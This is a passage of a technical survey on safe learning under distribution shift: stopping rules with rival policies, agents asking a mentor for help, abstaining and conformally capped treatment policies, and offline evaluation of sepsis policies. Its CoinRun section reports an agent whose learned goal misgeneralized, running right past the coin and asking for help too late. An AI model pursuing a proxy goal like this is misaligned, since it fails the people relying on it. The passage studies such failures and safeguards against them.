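To search for a rival, Rejectron can use any routine that finds the function with the fewest errors on a dataset. The dataset contains each labelled example n + 1 times and each accepted unlabelled example once, with the opposite of h's label. But for many classes of functions, nobody knows a fast routine. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that earlier methods took exponential time even for classifiers with a flat boundary. Researchers believe this slowness is unavoidable without assumptions about P.

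They therefore assume that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in training, but its average square among the new cases is 50. Some new cases must then be far from zero. Rejecting every case with a value above 4 or below -4 removes them, while rejecting only about 1 in 16,000 cases from P. The algorithm applies the same kind of check to all low-degree polynomials of the features. For several basic classes, this gave the first PQ learners whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

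*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) also uses the classifier's own answers to decide which cases to remove. Its method is much faster for rules that combine s alternatives, such as "fever and cough, or rash and headache". With d yes-or-no features, the running time falls from roughly d^(√s) to d^(log² s). If we ignore constants, with a million alternatives the exponent would fall from 1,000 to about 190, which is still far too slow to run. Hospital records also rarely follow the distributions that these proofs assume. The result matters mainly because it nearly closes the theoretical gap with learning without distribution shift.

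### Stopping partway through a sequence

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extended PQ learning to sequences of actions. Their learner has recordings of an expert's states and actions in one environment, but only of the same expert's states in a new one. Dashcam videos from another city, for example, show where drivers went but not how they turned the wheel. The learner returns a policy and a rule for when to stop. The policy is guaranteed to stop rarely in the old environment. In the new one, its expected cost before stopping is guaranteed to be not much higher than the expert's under the same stopping rule.

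The simplest approach is to run Rejectron separately at each of the H steps. Errors add up across steps, so each step needs a tolerance H times smaller. Since the amount of data grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, the learner needs H² times as many recordings, or 10,000 times as many for 100 steps.

Goel and colleagues avoid this cost with SeqRejectron, which judges a whole run at once:

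1. Keep every policy in a given class that matches all of the expert's recorded actions.
2. Choose any one of them as the base policy.
3. Use the state recordings from the new environment to select a small set of rivals, called validators, from the policies that remain.
4. Follow the base policy until at least one validator would choose a different action, then stop.

Suppose in every recorded drive, a painted line runs one metre from the kerb. One policy follows the line and another keeps a metre from the kerb, so both match all the recordings. In the new city, the line sometimes moves away from the kerb. If one of these is the base policy and the other is a validator, the car stops where they first disagree.

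### Why a few rivals are enough

The expert's own policy survives step 1, but the learner can't tell which survivor it is. So for each surviving policy, on nearly all recorded runs, some validator must disagree with the base policy no later than that survivor does. Using every survivor as a validator would achieve this, but it could make the car stop constantly in the old environment.

Suppose an opponent draws one survivor at random from a known distribution, and the learner draws 19 validators from the same distribution. On any given run, each of these 20 policies may depart from the base policy at some step. By the symmetry that conformal prediction also relies on, the opponent's policy has at most a 1 in 20 chance of departing before all the others.

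Although the learner doesn't know the opponent's distribution, the minimax theorem from game theory shows that a single way of drawing the 19 validators does equally well against every opponent, including one who always picks the expert's policy. This argument holds for any run length and any number of policies. The algorithm finds a suitable distribution by playing the game repeatedly, then draws several validator sets and combines them to make failure less likely.

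With a million policies, 100,000 recordings from each environment and 95% confidence, the theorem allows at most 189 validators. It limits stops in the old environment to about 5% of runs and the extra cost in the new one to about 22% of the largest possible total. These percentages are the same for runs of ten steps or a thousand, provided the number of policies doesn't grow with the length of the run. A class with a separate rule for each step brings back a factor of H, the number of steps. The largest possible total can also grow with the number of steps, unless costs are rare, as with a crash that happens at most once.

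### Experts who choose at random

An expert who sometimes varies her actions is harder to imitate, because two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. SeqRejectron then adds up the differences. If the base policy and a validator choose among actions with probabilities p and q, it adds

1 − Σ √(p(a) · q(a))

at each step, and stops when the total for any validator exceeds a threshold θ. If the base policy turns left half the time and a validator does so 60% of the time, each step adds about 0.005. With θ = 0.1, the policy stops at the 20th step.

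Goel and colleagues prove that this case requires more data. Even for a single decision, the number of labelled examples must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, where ε limits both the stopping rate and the extra cost. Halving ε therefore takes at least eight times as much data, compared with four times for experts who never vary. The proof covers learners that choose their base policy from the given class, as SeqRejectron does. For sequences of decisions, the best guarantee can require the data to grow as 1/ε⁵, and nobody knows whether a better algorithm could reduce this to 1/ε³.

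### What stopping leaves out

Neither of the two guarantees penalizes stopping in the new environment. A car that halts at the first junction of every trip there incurs no further penalty, so it satisfies the second guarantee, and the first applies only to the old environment. If the environments are similar, another result limits stops in the new one too, but the limit is looser because the policy may steer itself into unfamiliar states. None of the results accounts for the consequences of stopping itself, such as when a car stops in the middle of a motorway.

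Goel and colleagues also analyse a policy that hands control to the expert when it stops, and compare the cost of the entire run with the cost if the expert had been in control throughout. This rules out a policy that drives up to the edge of a cliff before handing over. But the analysis assumes the expert takes over immediately and performs as well as usual, whereas a driver who has been reading for an hour may need several seconds to work out what is happening.

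A more serious limit is that the method needs recordings from the new environment. A hospital could supply these for a ward whose records show patients' conditions but not their exact doses. It has none for group C, because the hospital's doctors have never treated such patients. Similarly, a car can learn when to stop in a blizzard only after someone has driven through one and left a route to learn from.

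The expert must also behave the same way in both places, and the class must contain the expert's policy. A modified version of SeqRejectron drops these requirements, but its guarantee worsens with √Δ, where Δ measures how often even the best policy in the class departs from the expert at some point in a run. If that policy has a 0.1% chance of departing at each step, Δ is about 10% after 100 steps, and √Δ is about 0.3. A small mismatch at each step can therefore restore much of the dependence on run length.

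### Asking a mentor

A policy that can ask for help while it works doesn't need training data from every new situation. Cohen and Hutter (2020) studied agents that combine Bayesian reasoning with requests to a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the Bayesian approach needs a prior that includes the true environment, or something close to it, and requires calculations that are infeasible in many realistic settings. Their method instead relies on similarity between cases.

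In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, but the agent never observes this probability. It aims to make the product of these probabilities over all rounds nearly as high as the mentor's. The product matters because small risks accumulate. If every round is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is only 37%.

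The method assumes that an action the mentor chose for one case is nearly as safe in a similar case as the mentor's own choice would be. Specifically, it assumes that using the action from a case at distance D changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L · D, for some constant L. For example, if the mentor chose a low dose for a 50-year-old patient and L is 0.002 per year of age, giving the same dose to a 53-year-old adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

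The agent keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following and lowers the weights of policies that contradict the mentor's answers. In each round, it draws a policy according to these weights. Before acting, it looks for the most similar case in which the mentor chose the action this policy recommends. If that case is too different, it asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random, to keep the weights accurate. The weights limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

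Plaut and colleagues prove that the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. If the class has finite VC dimension, the inputs must not concentrate too heavily in any small region, but under a stricter limit on the class, the inputs can arrive in any order. The mentor must also be safe, since an agent that matches a careless mentor will be careless too.

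The guaranteed limit on how often the agent asks for help can fall extremely slowly when cases have many features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls as T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of rounds and n the number of features. With one feature and a million rounds, the limit is 10%. With ten features it is 72%, and reaching 10% would take 10⁴² rounds. An agent could ask less often in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

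### When requests cannot become rare

If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, even similarity between cases isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks for help in a share of cases approaching zero can then be almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the inputs into many sections and chooses the right action in each by a coin toss, so a request for help in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests. The agent makes no request in at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there. With L = 1 and inputs between 0 and 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. But the agent makes around 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

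Without the similarity assumption, a single mistake could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can't both ask rarely and avoid all mistakes, even if the mentor's policy belongs to a simple class. A designer therefore needs to know a lot about the problem before trusting an agent to ask less often.

### Actions with lasting effects

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) also require it to earn rewards in an environment that is never reset and where actions have permanent effects. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two doors, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that can't ask for help has no way to tell which is which.

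Many earlier guarantees, including the reward guarantees in Cohen and Hutter's line of work, compare an agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state. An agent that chose the wrong door would count as optimal by that standard, because nothing it did afterwards could help. The 2025 paper instead starts the agent and the mentor in the same state and compares the rewards each collects on its own path. It proves that the average difference in reward and how often the agent asks for help both approach zero under similar assumptions, even with infinitely many states. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows.

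All these comparisons use the mentor's choices as the standard. If the mentor is a doctor who never prescribes the drug in group B, the agent learns to leave those patients untreated and soon stops asking about them. The agent would ask the mentor about the first patient from group C if its similarity measure put her far from earlier patients. It could then use the answer for similar patients later, as a "knows what it knows" learner does.

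### An agent that asked too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested requests for help in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the game was changed so that the coin could be anywhere, the agent kept running to the right and often missed it. The agent could ask for help from a mentor, a second agent trained on the changed game.

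The experimenters first made the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including the probability of its most likely action, and set the thresholds using its behaviour in the original game. Over 1,000 levels, the agent performed better with each of the five methods than without help. But it asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it encountered a coin in the middle of the level.

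Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector to find unfamiliar screens. This worked somewhat better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But an agent that asked for help just as often, at random times, did much better than the five uncertainty methods and about as well as the detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because they brought in the mentor earlier in the level.

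To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two more systems on the changed game itself to decide when to ask for help. Both far outperformed the other methods. The table shows how often each asked.

| Information used | Coin on screen | No coin on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first system learned to ask for help when it saw a coin, while the second mostly asked near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features did not represent the coin. The agent had never needed to recognise it, because it could win just by running right.

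This is a problem for any method that relies on an agent's own features. If those features omit the coin, a screen with a coin in the middle can look almost identical to a familiar one, so a similarity check would not trigger a request for help. SeqRejectron could catch the error only if its policy class included a policy that responds to the coin. Such a policy would match the recordings from the original game but would choose different actions from a policy that always runs right once the coin was somewhere else.

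Goel and colleagues later tested SeqRejectron on a simulated lunar lander, with more encouraging results. The old environment had no wind, while the new one had a sideways wind and a stronger initial push. The learner used 30 recordings from each and handed over to the expert when it stopped. Over 20 trials with a suitable threshold, it almost never handed over in the old environment but often did in the new one, and it performed better with these handovers than when acting alone. Adding validators increased handovers at first, but further additions soon made little difference.

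The lander had several advantages over the CoinRun agent. Its inputs directly described its position and speed, which the wind affects, and the experimenters chose its validators using recordings from the windy environment. They also tuned the expert to land in the wind, so handing over was a good choice. The theorems don't apply to this version, because the experimenters selected only three validators and used a shortcut instead of the procedure in the proofs.

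## Policies trained or calibrated to decline, 2023 to 2026

The agent in CoinRun asked for help too late because its designers added the requests after training, using features that left out the coin. Other researchers have made declining part of the learning problem, either by training a policy to abstain or by using held-out records to decide how far it may depart from existing practice. These policies can decline because outcomes are noisy, two options are nearly equal, or records are missing, and a policy that reacts to one of these may ignore the others.

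### Declining when labels are random

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data*, call examples uninformative if their labels are nearly as random as coin tosses. In cancer, one of their motivating cases, laboratories routinely test for only a few common mutations, so if a patient's tumour depends on some other gene, its course looks random given the test results. Software that could identify such patients would give doctors a reason to test more genes.

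Their method trains a predictor f, which guesses the label, and a selector g, which decides whether to use the guess. Nobody records which examples are uninformative, so the selector has to learn from the predictor's mistakes. It minimises the sum, over all training examples, of

β · [f is wrong and g accepts] + [f is right and g declines],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weight β is needed because a guess about a coin toss is still right half the time.

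When β = 3 and the predictor is right 90% of the time, accepting has an expected loss of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 per example and declining has 0.9, so the selector accepts. If the predictor is right half the time, accepting has an expected loss of 1.5 and declining has 0.5, so the selector declines. The two losses are equal at 75% accuracy, which is also the threshold Chow's rule gives when the loss for rejecting is 0.25. Here, though, the selector estimates accuracy from mistakes instead of using the model's output probabilities. In the data model of Zhang and colleagues, the best predictor is right more than 75% of the time on informative examples and less than 75% on the rest, so β = 3 separates them.

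A theorem shows that the selector finds the informative region if it has enough data and a good enough predictor. With a million selectors to choose from, the theorem requires about 3 million examples to keep the selector's error rate below 5%, even when labels are perfect in one region and coin tosses in the other.

The experiments used datasets built from images whose labels could be corrupted. In one, photographs of clothing were informative and handwritten digits were not. In another, house numbers from 0 to 4 were informative and those from 5 to 9 were not. The score below is average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks every informative image above every uninformative one. The results are for a quarter of the data and the smallest difference in noise between the two kinds of image.

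| Method | Clothing and digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's own confidence | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Selector, separate network | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Selector, sharing the predictor's network | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The selector usually did better than other published methods, but plain confidence was often close behind.

This kind of selector declines when outcomes are noisy. It would decline to predict outcomes in a group where 55% recover with a drug and 45% without it, even though the choice of treatment is easy. In group B of the hospital example, it would accept the prediction that an untreated patient will not recover, which is right 80% of the time. Group C has no records, so it adds nothing to the loss whether the selector accepts its patients or declines them.

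### Declining when good policies disagree

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, judge a policy by the outcomes of its decisions instead of the accuracy of its predictions. They consider two treatments and outcomes between 0 and 1. If the policy abstains on a patient, it earns

(Y(1) + Y(0))/2 + p,

the average of her two potential outcomes plus a fixed bonus p. This is what a coin toss between the treatments would earn on average, plus the bonus. The better treatment beats a coin toss by half the difference between the two, so abstaining is best when the average effect is smaller than 2p.

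With p = 0.04, the policy should abstain if the effect is below 8 percentage points. In group A, giving the drug earns 0.75 and abstaining earns 0.675 + 0.04 = 0.715, so the policy should give the drug. It should also act in the group where 55% recover with a drug and 45% without it, because noise in individual outcomes doesn't affect the comparison. It should abstain where the two recovery rates are 60.1% and 60.0%, so the bonus rewards abstention on near ties.

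The true effects are unknown, and the algorithm never estimates them for individual patients. It starts with a class of simple policies, such as small decision trees, and takes these steps:

1. Split the records in half. On one half, find the policy π̂ with the highest value under inverse propensity weighting.
2. Keep every policy in the class whose estimated value on that half is close to that of π̂.
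3. Turn each of these into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with π̂.
4. On the other half, choose the abstaining policy with the highest estimated value, including the bonus.

Suppose a drug harms patients under 40, helps those over 60 and makes no difference in between, and each policy in the class treats everyone above some age. If π̂ has a cutoff of 52, the policies with cutoffs from 41 to 59 might all be close enough to keep. The policy with a cutoff of 41 leads to abstention between 41 and 52, and the one with a cutoff of 59 to abstention between 52 and 59. If patients are spread evenly over these ages, step 4 will probably choose the wider range, because it earns more bonuses. The final policy then treats everyone over 52, including those between 52 and 60, for whom the drug makes no difference. This happens because it abstains only where π̂ disagrees with a single rival,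 whereas Rejectron can remove the disagreements with several rivals in turn.

### What the guarantee promises

Let n be the number of records, d the VC dimension of the policy class and δ the allowed probability of failure. The propensity of treatment must lie between κ and 1 − κ for every patient. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, compared with the best policy in the class that always acts, the loss is at most a constant times

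(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p n κ²).

Apart from the logarithm, this bound falls in proportion to 1/n, while the usual bound for policies that always act falls in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as many records therefore reduce this bound to about a quarter and the usual one to half. Near ties cause the slower rate, since it takes a lot of data to tell which of two similar treatments is better. An abstaining policy earns the bonus in those cases and doesn't have to identify the better treatment.

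The new bound is tighter only in large samples. If we ignore constants and set d = 3, p = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, it is tighter from about 84,000 records when a fair coin decided each treatment, and from about 2.8 million when κ is 0.1. The bound also counts the bonus for abstaining as real value. Sawarni and colleagues show that if a coin toss replaces each abstention and the bonus is removed, the loss shrinks at the usual slower rate.

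If the propensities are unknown, the algorithm replaces each weighted outcome with a model's prediction, corrected by the weighted error of that prediction for the treatment the patient received. This "doubly robust" version adds a term to the bound that depends on the product of the errors in the propensity and outcome models. If the estimated propensities and predicted outcomes are all off by 0.1, κ is 0.2 and p is 0.04, the added term is 0.125, again ignoring constants. Halving both errors reduces it to 0.008.

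The bound also leads to a method that always acts. Suppose every patient's average treatment effect is at least h in one direction or the other. With a bonus of h/2, abstaining never earns more than the better treatment. The learner can run the algorithm with that bonus on two-thirds of the records, then use the remaining third to decide the cases where the algorithm abstained.

### No guarantee without overlap

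The bound contains 1/κ², so reducing the smallest propensity from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound 100 times larger. At a propensity of zero, the bound is infinite. The assumption on κ is the strict overlap that D'Amour and colleagues studied, and group B violates it for every κ above zero.

Suppose the hospital runs the algorithm anyway and counts the missing treated patients in group B as zero in the weighted estimate. For this group, the estimated value is then 0 for giving the drug, 0.20 for not giving it, and 0.10 + p for abstaining. If the bonus p is below 0.10, step 4 favours leaving the group untreated over abstaining. If the hospital instead scores recovery as 0 and failure as −1, the algorithm favours giving everyone in the group the untested drug, as plain inverse propensity weighting did.

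The bonus formula also describes a real fallback in group B poorly. If abstaining means doctors continue to withhold the drug, 20% of these patients recover, but if the drug would cure 90%, the formula values abstention at 0.55 + p.

Group C affects neither half of the records, so any abstention there is a side effect of how the policies extrapolate. In the age example, all policies in the class agree on treating a 95-year-old, so the algorithm gives her the drug even if no patient in the records was older than 80.

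### Using abstention to pass a safety test

Sawarni and colleagues also use abstention to improve an existing policy safely, as Thomas and colleagues did with their single test. They run the algorithm on training records with several bonuses, starting with the smallest, and replace each abstention with the existing policy's decision. They then test each policy on separate records and return the first one whose lower confidence bound shows an improvement. With k bonuses, each test uses an error level of δ/k, so the overall chance of a wrong approval is at most δ.

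Abstaining makes the test easier to pass because patients on whom the old and new policies agree add no noise to the estimated improvement. Suppose a candidate policy changes the treatment of half of all patients, and about half recover under either option. The change raises the recovery rate by 2 percentage points for 40% of all patients and by 20 points for the other 10%. With five bonuses, δ = 0.05 and treatments originally assigned by coin toss, this policy would need about 6,900 test patients to pass if the estimates match the truth. A version that abstains on the 40% with the small gain would lose less than a third of the improvement and need about 2,700.

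The simulations used synthetic data with known propensities, an error level of 5% and 100 repetitions per setting. They separately varied the noise in outcomes and how much the existing policy could be improved. They compared the abstaining method with two versions of the method by Thomas and colleagues and with a plain welfare maximiser, which picks the policy with the highest estimated value and then applies the same safety test. With up to 500 records, the welfare maximiser did best. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements most often and had the largest average gain among accepted policies. Its rate of wrong approvals stayed at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions.

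The poor results with few records may be due to the extra data splitting and the stricter tests, which allow a 1% error for each of the five bonuses instead of 5% for one policy. The experiments had overlap throughout, so they provide no evidence about group B.

### Abstention as protection against changed outcomes

Records can also be misleading because treatments have changed since the data were collected. Sawarni and colleagues consider the worst case when the distribution of potential outcomes may shift by at most α. The value of a policy that commits to one treatment can fall by α, because the whole shift may affect that treatment. The value of a coin toss can fall by only α/2, because each treatment has a 50% chance of being used. Maximising the worst-case value is therefore equivalent to maximising the value with an abstention bonus of α/2.

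In group A, with α = 0.1, the worst case is 0.65 for the drug and 0.625 for a coin toss, so the policy gives the drug. With α = 0.2, the worst cases are 0.55 and 0.575, so the policy tosses a coin. This gives the bonus a concrete meaning only when the fallback is randomisation. It covers changes in how patients respond, but not the arrival of patients like those in group C.

### Capping the departure from a safe policy

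Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy π₀ whose risk is known to be acceptable and a new policy π that should earn more but is untested. They combine the two by giving each action a probability proportional to

min(π(a|x), β · π₀(a|x)).

A very small β yields the safe policy, and a very large β yields the new policy. The table shows a made-up example of choosing between three doses, with β = 5.

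| Dose | Safe policy | New policy | After the cap | After rescaling to a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| High | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The cap reduces use of the high dose from 60% to 11%. Because of the rescaling, this is still 11 times the dose's probability under the safe policy, so β does not itself limit the final ratio.

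To choose β, the method uses records collected under the safe policy. It reweights them to represent the capped policy, much as Thomas and colleagues did for their test. It then computes the average loss, adding one imaginary patient with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. It starts with the smallest β, raises it in steps, and stops before the adjusted average exceeds the permitted risk.

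Suppose the hospital has 100 records, one of them for the high dose, and no patient was harmed. With a permitted risk of 15%, the search stops at a β of about 8.6, and the policy gives 18% of patients the high dose. If the one high-dose patient had been harmed, the search would have stopped at about 3.5, and the policy would give 8% of patients that dose. With 1,000 records in the same proportions and no harm, the new policy passes without a cap.

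The method therefore keeps the safe policy when the records include harm, and also when there are very few records, because the imaginary patient alone then raises the risk above the permitted level.

### Choosing a policy by its own limit

Estimating the risk of many candidate policies and picking the least cautious one that looks safe would be easier, but it would favour policies whose risk was underestimated by chance. The policy of Osama and colleagues similarly favours actions whose limits are too low.

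Prinster and colleagues choose the policy as part of the calibration. The candidates, indexed by β, lie on a single path from the safe policy to the new one, and the search stops at the first β that fails, even if a later one would pass. To prove that this limits the risk, they compare the search with a hypothetical one that also uses the next patient's loss. The hypothetical search treats all patients alike, so the risk is within the limit for every β up to its stopping point. The actual search uses the largest possible loss for the next patient, so it stops no later than the hypothetical one and also keeps the risk within the limit.

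This is not quite enough, because the real stopping point depends on which patient is missing from the records. The final guarantee is an expected loss of at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where α is the permitted risk, B the largest possible loss and ε the average relative change in β when one record is replaced by another. With α = 0.15, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit rises from 15% to 16.7%. In the dose example a single patient's outcome can move β from 8.6 to 3.5, so ε could be much larger when an action has few records. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too slow to compute over several rounds of learning, so the experiments use approximations.

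### Three experiments with risk limits

Prinster and colleagues ran an experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, which another model had split into separate claims. Their system drops claims whose confidence score is below a threshold and aims to limit the share of false claims among the rest. A higher threshold can increase this share. For example, if one of ten claims is false and the threshold removes five true ones, the share rises from 10% to 20%. Earlier conformal methods assumed that a stricter setting never increases the loss. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target at every level tested, and the system kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The experiment tested the general search procedure, not the cap on a policy.

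They tested the cap on three datasets, about robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. In each test, an algorithm chose which records to learn from next. They labelled some records as infeasible, mostly the unusual ones that such an algorithm tends to pick. The method held the rate of infeasible choices to the permitted 20% while prediction errors fell, in some cases lower than without a cap.

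In the last task, a small language model with 14 million parameters had to improve sequences of 32 symbols, a synthetic stand-in for protein design. Without a cap on infeasible sequences, their share rose to over 80%. With a cap above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than without one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Few hospitals would accept a limit that loose, so this result doesn't show that risk can be kept low without hurting performance.

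If the safe policy never gives the drug in group B, the cap there is β times zero, so the capped policy never gives it either. The formal guarantee excludes this case because it requires both policies to give every action a nonzero probability. The same β applies to all patients, so harm in one group also restricts treatment in the others. Prinster and colleagues note that the limit is an average over patients and assumes that the mix of contexts stays the same. The limit therefore doesn't cover group C, where nobody has shown that the safe policy is safe.

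*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a controller that switches at each step between a trained policy and a fallback that provably reaches a goal, such as holding a pendulum upright. The choice depends on the trained policy's own estimate of future rewards and a random draw. The guarantee comes from the fallback, and the switch does not check whether the training data covered the current state.

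### Treating only when harm looks unlikely

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, limit how many individual patients a policy may harm, even if it improves the average. They count a patient as harmed if she would recover without treatment but not with it, and require that

P(the next patient is treated and harmed) ≤ α.

This limit is on harmed patients as a share of all patients, not of those treated. With α = 5%, the expected number harmed among 1,000 patients is at most 50, so a policy may treat 100 patients and harm half of those it treats.

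The method gives each new patient a p-value for the hypothesis that treatment would harm her, and treats her only if this is at most α. Nobody can observe harm directly, since each patient has only one outcome, so Jin and Egami count everyone who might have been harmed. These are the treated patients who did not recover and the untreated patients who did. In a trial that assigns treatment by coin toss, the p-value is

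(1 + H) / (1 + m),

where m is the number of patients in the calibration set and H is how many of them might have been harmed and rank at least as high as the new patient. The ranking comes from models fitted to separate records. It places patients with a large expected benefit relative to their possible harm at the top.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 5%, the method treats a new patient only if H is at most 4. With 18 or fewer calibration patients, it treats nobody, because the p-value is at least 1/19 even when H is zero. At α = 2.5%, it needs at least 39 calibration patients before it can treat anyone.

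The proof compares this p-value with an ideal one computed from the patients who would actually be harmed. If the new patient is exchangeable with the others, the ideal value is at most α with probability at most α. The actual p-value counts everyone who might have been harmed, which can only raise it for a patient whom treatment would harm. The limit therefore holds even if the models behind the ranking are wrong, although fewer patients benefit if the ranking is poor.

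### An untested drug can still pass

Records of treated patients give a tighter limit on possible harm in some groups, and records of untreated patients do in others. In group A, 75% recover with the drug, so it can harm at most 25%. In group B, only 20% recover without the drug, so it can harm at most 20%. For each group, the method uses the records that give the lower limit and reweights them to match the population.

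In the hospital example, this can lead the method to give the drug to everyone in group B, where nobody has ever tried it, and withhold it from group A. Suppose the models assume that the drug adds 15 percentage points in every group. Group B then ranks above group A because it has the same expected benefit and less possible harm. With the 200 records from the two groups as the calibration set, the p-value is about 10% in group B and 23% in group A, so at α = 15% only group B gets the drug.

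The guarantee still holds. Even if the drug cures nobody in group B, it harms only 20% of that half of the population, or 10% of all patients. The theorem formally requires every propensity to be above zero, but the calculation would be nearly the same if doctors gave the drug to one patient in 10,000.

A simpler version by Jin and Egami calibrates only on treated patients. If the propensity in group B is 1 in 10,000, the new patient's weight is so large that her p-value is about 99%, and she does not receive the drug. This version can't treat a patient whose propensity is below about the level at which the limits of Osama and colleagues become uninformative.

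Jin and Egami also suggest calibrating within subgroups. The p-value in group B is then 21/101, or 21%, so at α = 15% the group stays untreated. Group C has no records, so its p-value is 1 and its patients also stay untreated. Unlike the other methods in this section, this version reliably withholds treatment when a group is missing from the data. But its output doesn't show that missing data was the reason, and it doesn't count failing to treat someone as harm, even if she would have recovered only with the drug.

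### Persuading people out of conspiracy beliefs

In simulations with 500 to 2,000 records and a 10% limit on the harm rate, the method stayed close to the limit, while three alternatives far exceeded it. Jin and Egami set the potential outcomes so that harm was as common as the observed data allowed. This violated an assumption of one alternative, and another was not designed to limit harm. When treatment in the records was not randomised, the method had to estimate its weights. The harm rate then stayed near the limit if either the propensity model or the outcome models were correct, but could exceed it moderately if both were wrong.

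They also applied the method to an experiment in which participants named a conspiracy theory they believed in and then talked to ChatGPT. Some conversations were meant to change the participant's mind, and the others were neutral. An outcome counted as good if the participant's belief score afterwards was below 50 out of 100. The limit on harm was 2.5%, and the test set had 667 participants.

| Policy | People treated | Estimated upper limit on harm | Good outcomes |
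|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| New method, ranking by benefit and harm | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| New method, ranking by harm alone | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

When it ranked people by benefit and harm, the method withheld the persuasive conversation from 62 of them. This lowered the estimated limit on harm by about 1.5 percentage points and the rate of good outcomes by 2 points. The harm estimates have standard errors of about 1 point, so the test set is too small to confirm that harm was below 2.5%. Treatment was randomised and most participants received it, so the method excluded the 62 people because of their predicted outcomes, not because the experiment lacked evidence about people like them.

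## Tests on hospital records, robots and language-model agents, 2018 to 2026

Jin and Egami could check their policy against an experiment that assigned conversations at random. Researchers who study intensive care rarely have such data, because they work from records of treatments that doctors chose. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) learned a policy from such records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust both doses as the patient's condition changes.

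### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician sorts patients' conditions into clusters, divides doses of fluids and vasopressors into a grid, and recommends the combination with the highest estimated long-term value for each cluster. Critics object that such a policy tends to recommend doses clinicians rarely gave. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, explain that estimates for rare treatments are extrapolations, and that picking the highest estimate favours treatments whose value can't be verified from the records. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robots.

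A rare dose could still be the right one. If every doctor in a hospital starts vasopressors late, a policy that starts them early will look unusual whether it is better or worse. The hospital's records can't show which, because they contain almost no outcomes for patients who received the drug early.

### Two estimates of the same policy

Pei and colleagues tested several policies on 500 patients from MIMIC-III, a large database of intensive-care stays, with about ten decisions per patient. Suppose that at each decision, a new policy recommends a dose that doctors gave 80% of the time. About 54 of the 500 records would then match the policy from start to finish. At 30%, the expected number would be 0.003.

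Analysts therefore have to estimate the policy's value indirectly. Fitted Q evaluation trains a model to predict the total reward if the policy made all the remaining decisions, which requires predictions for doses nobody gave. A doubly robust estimate corrects these predictions with weighted outcomes from the records. The weights become very large when the old and new policies differ, so Pei and colleagues capped them at 20 per decision.

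In the table, survival is worth 1 and death −1, with a discount of 1% per step. The second policy is a neural-network version of the AI Clinician's approach.

| Policy | Doubly robust | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| AI Clinician approach | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Random doses | −1.50 | 0.40 |

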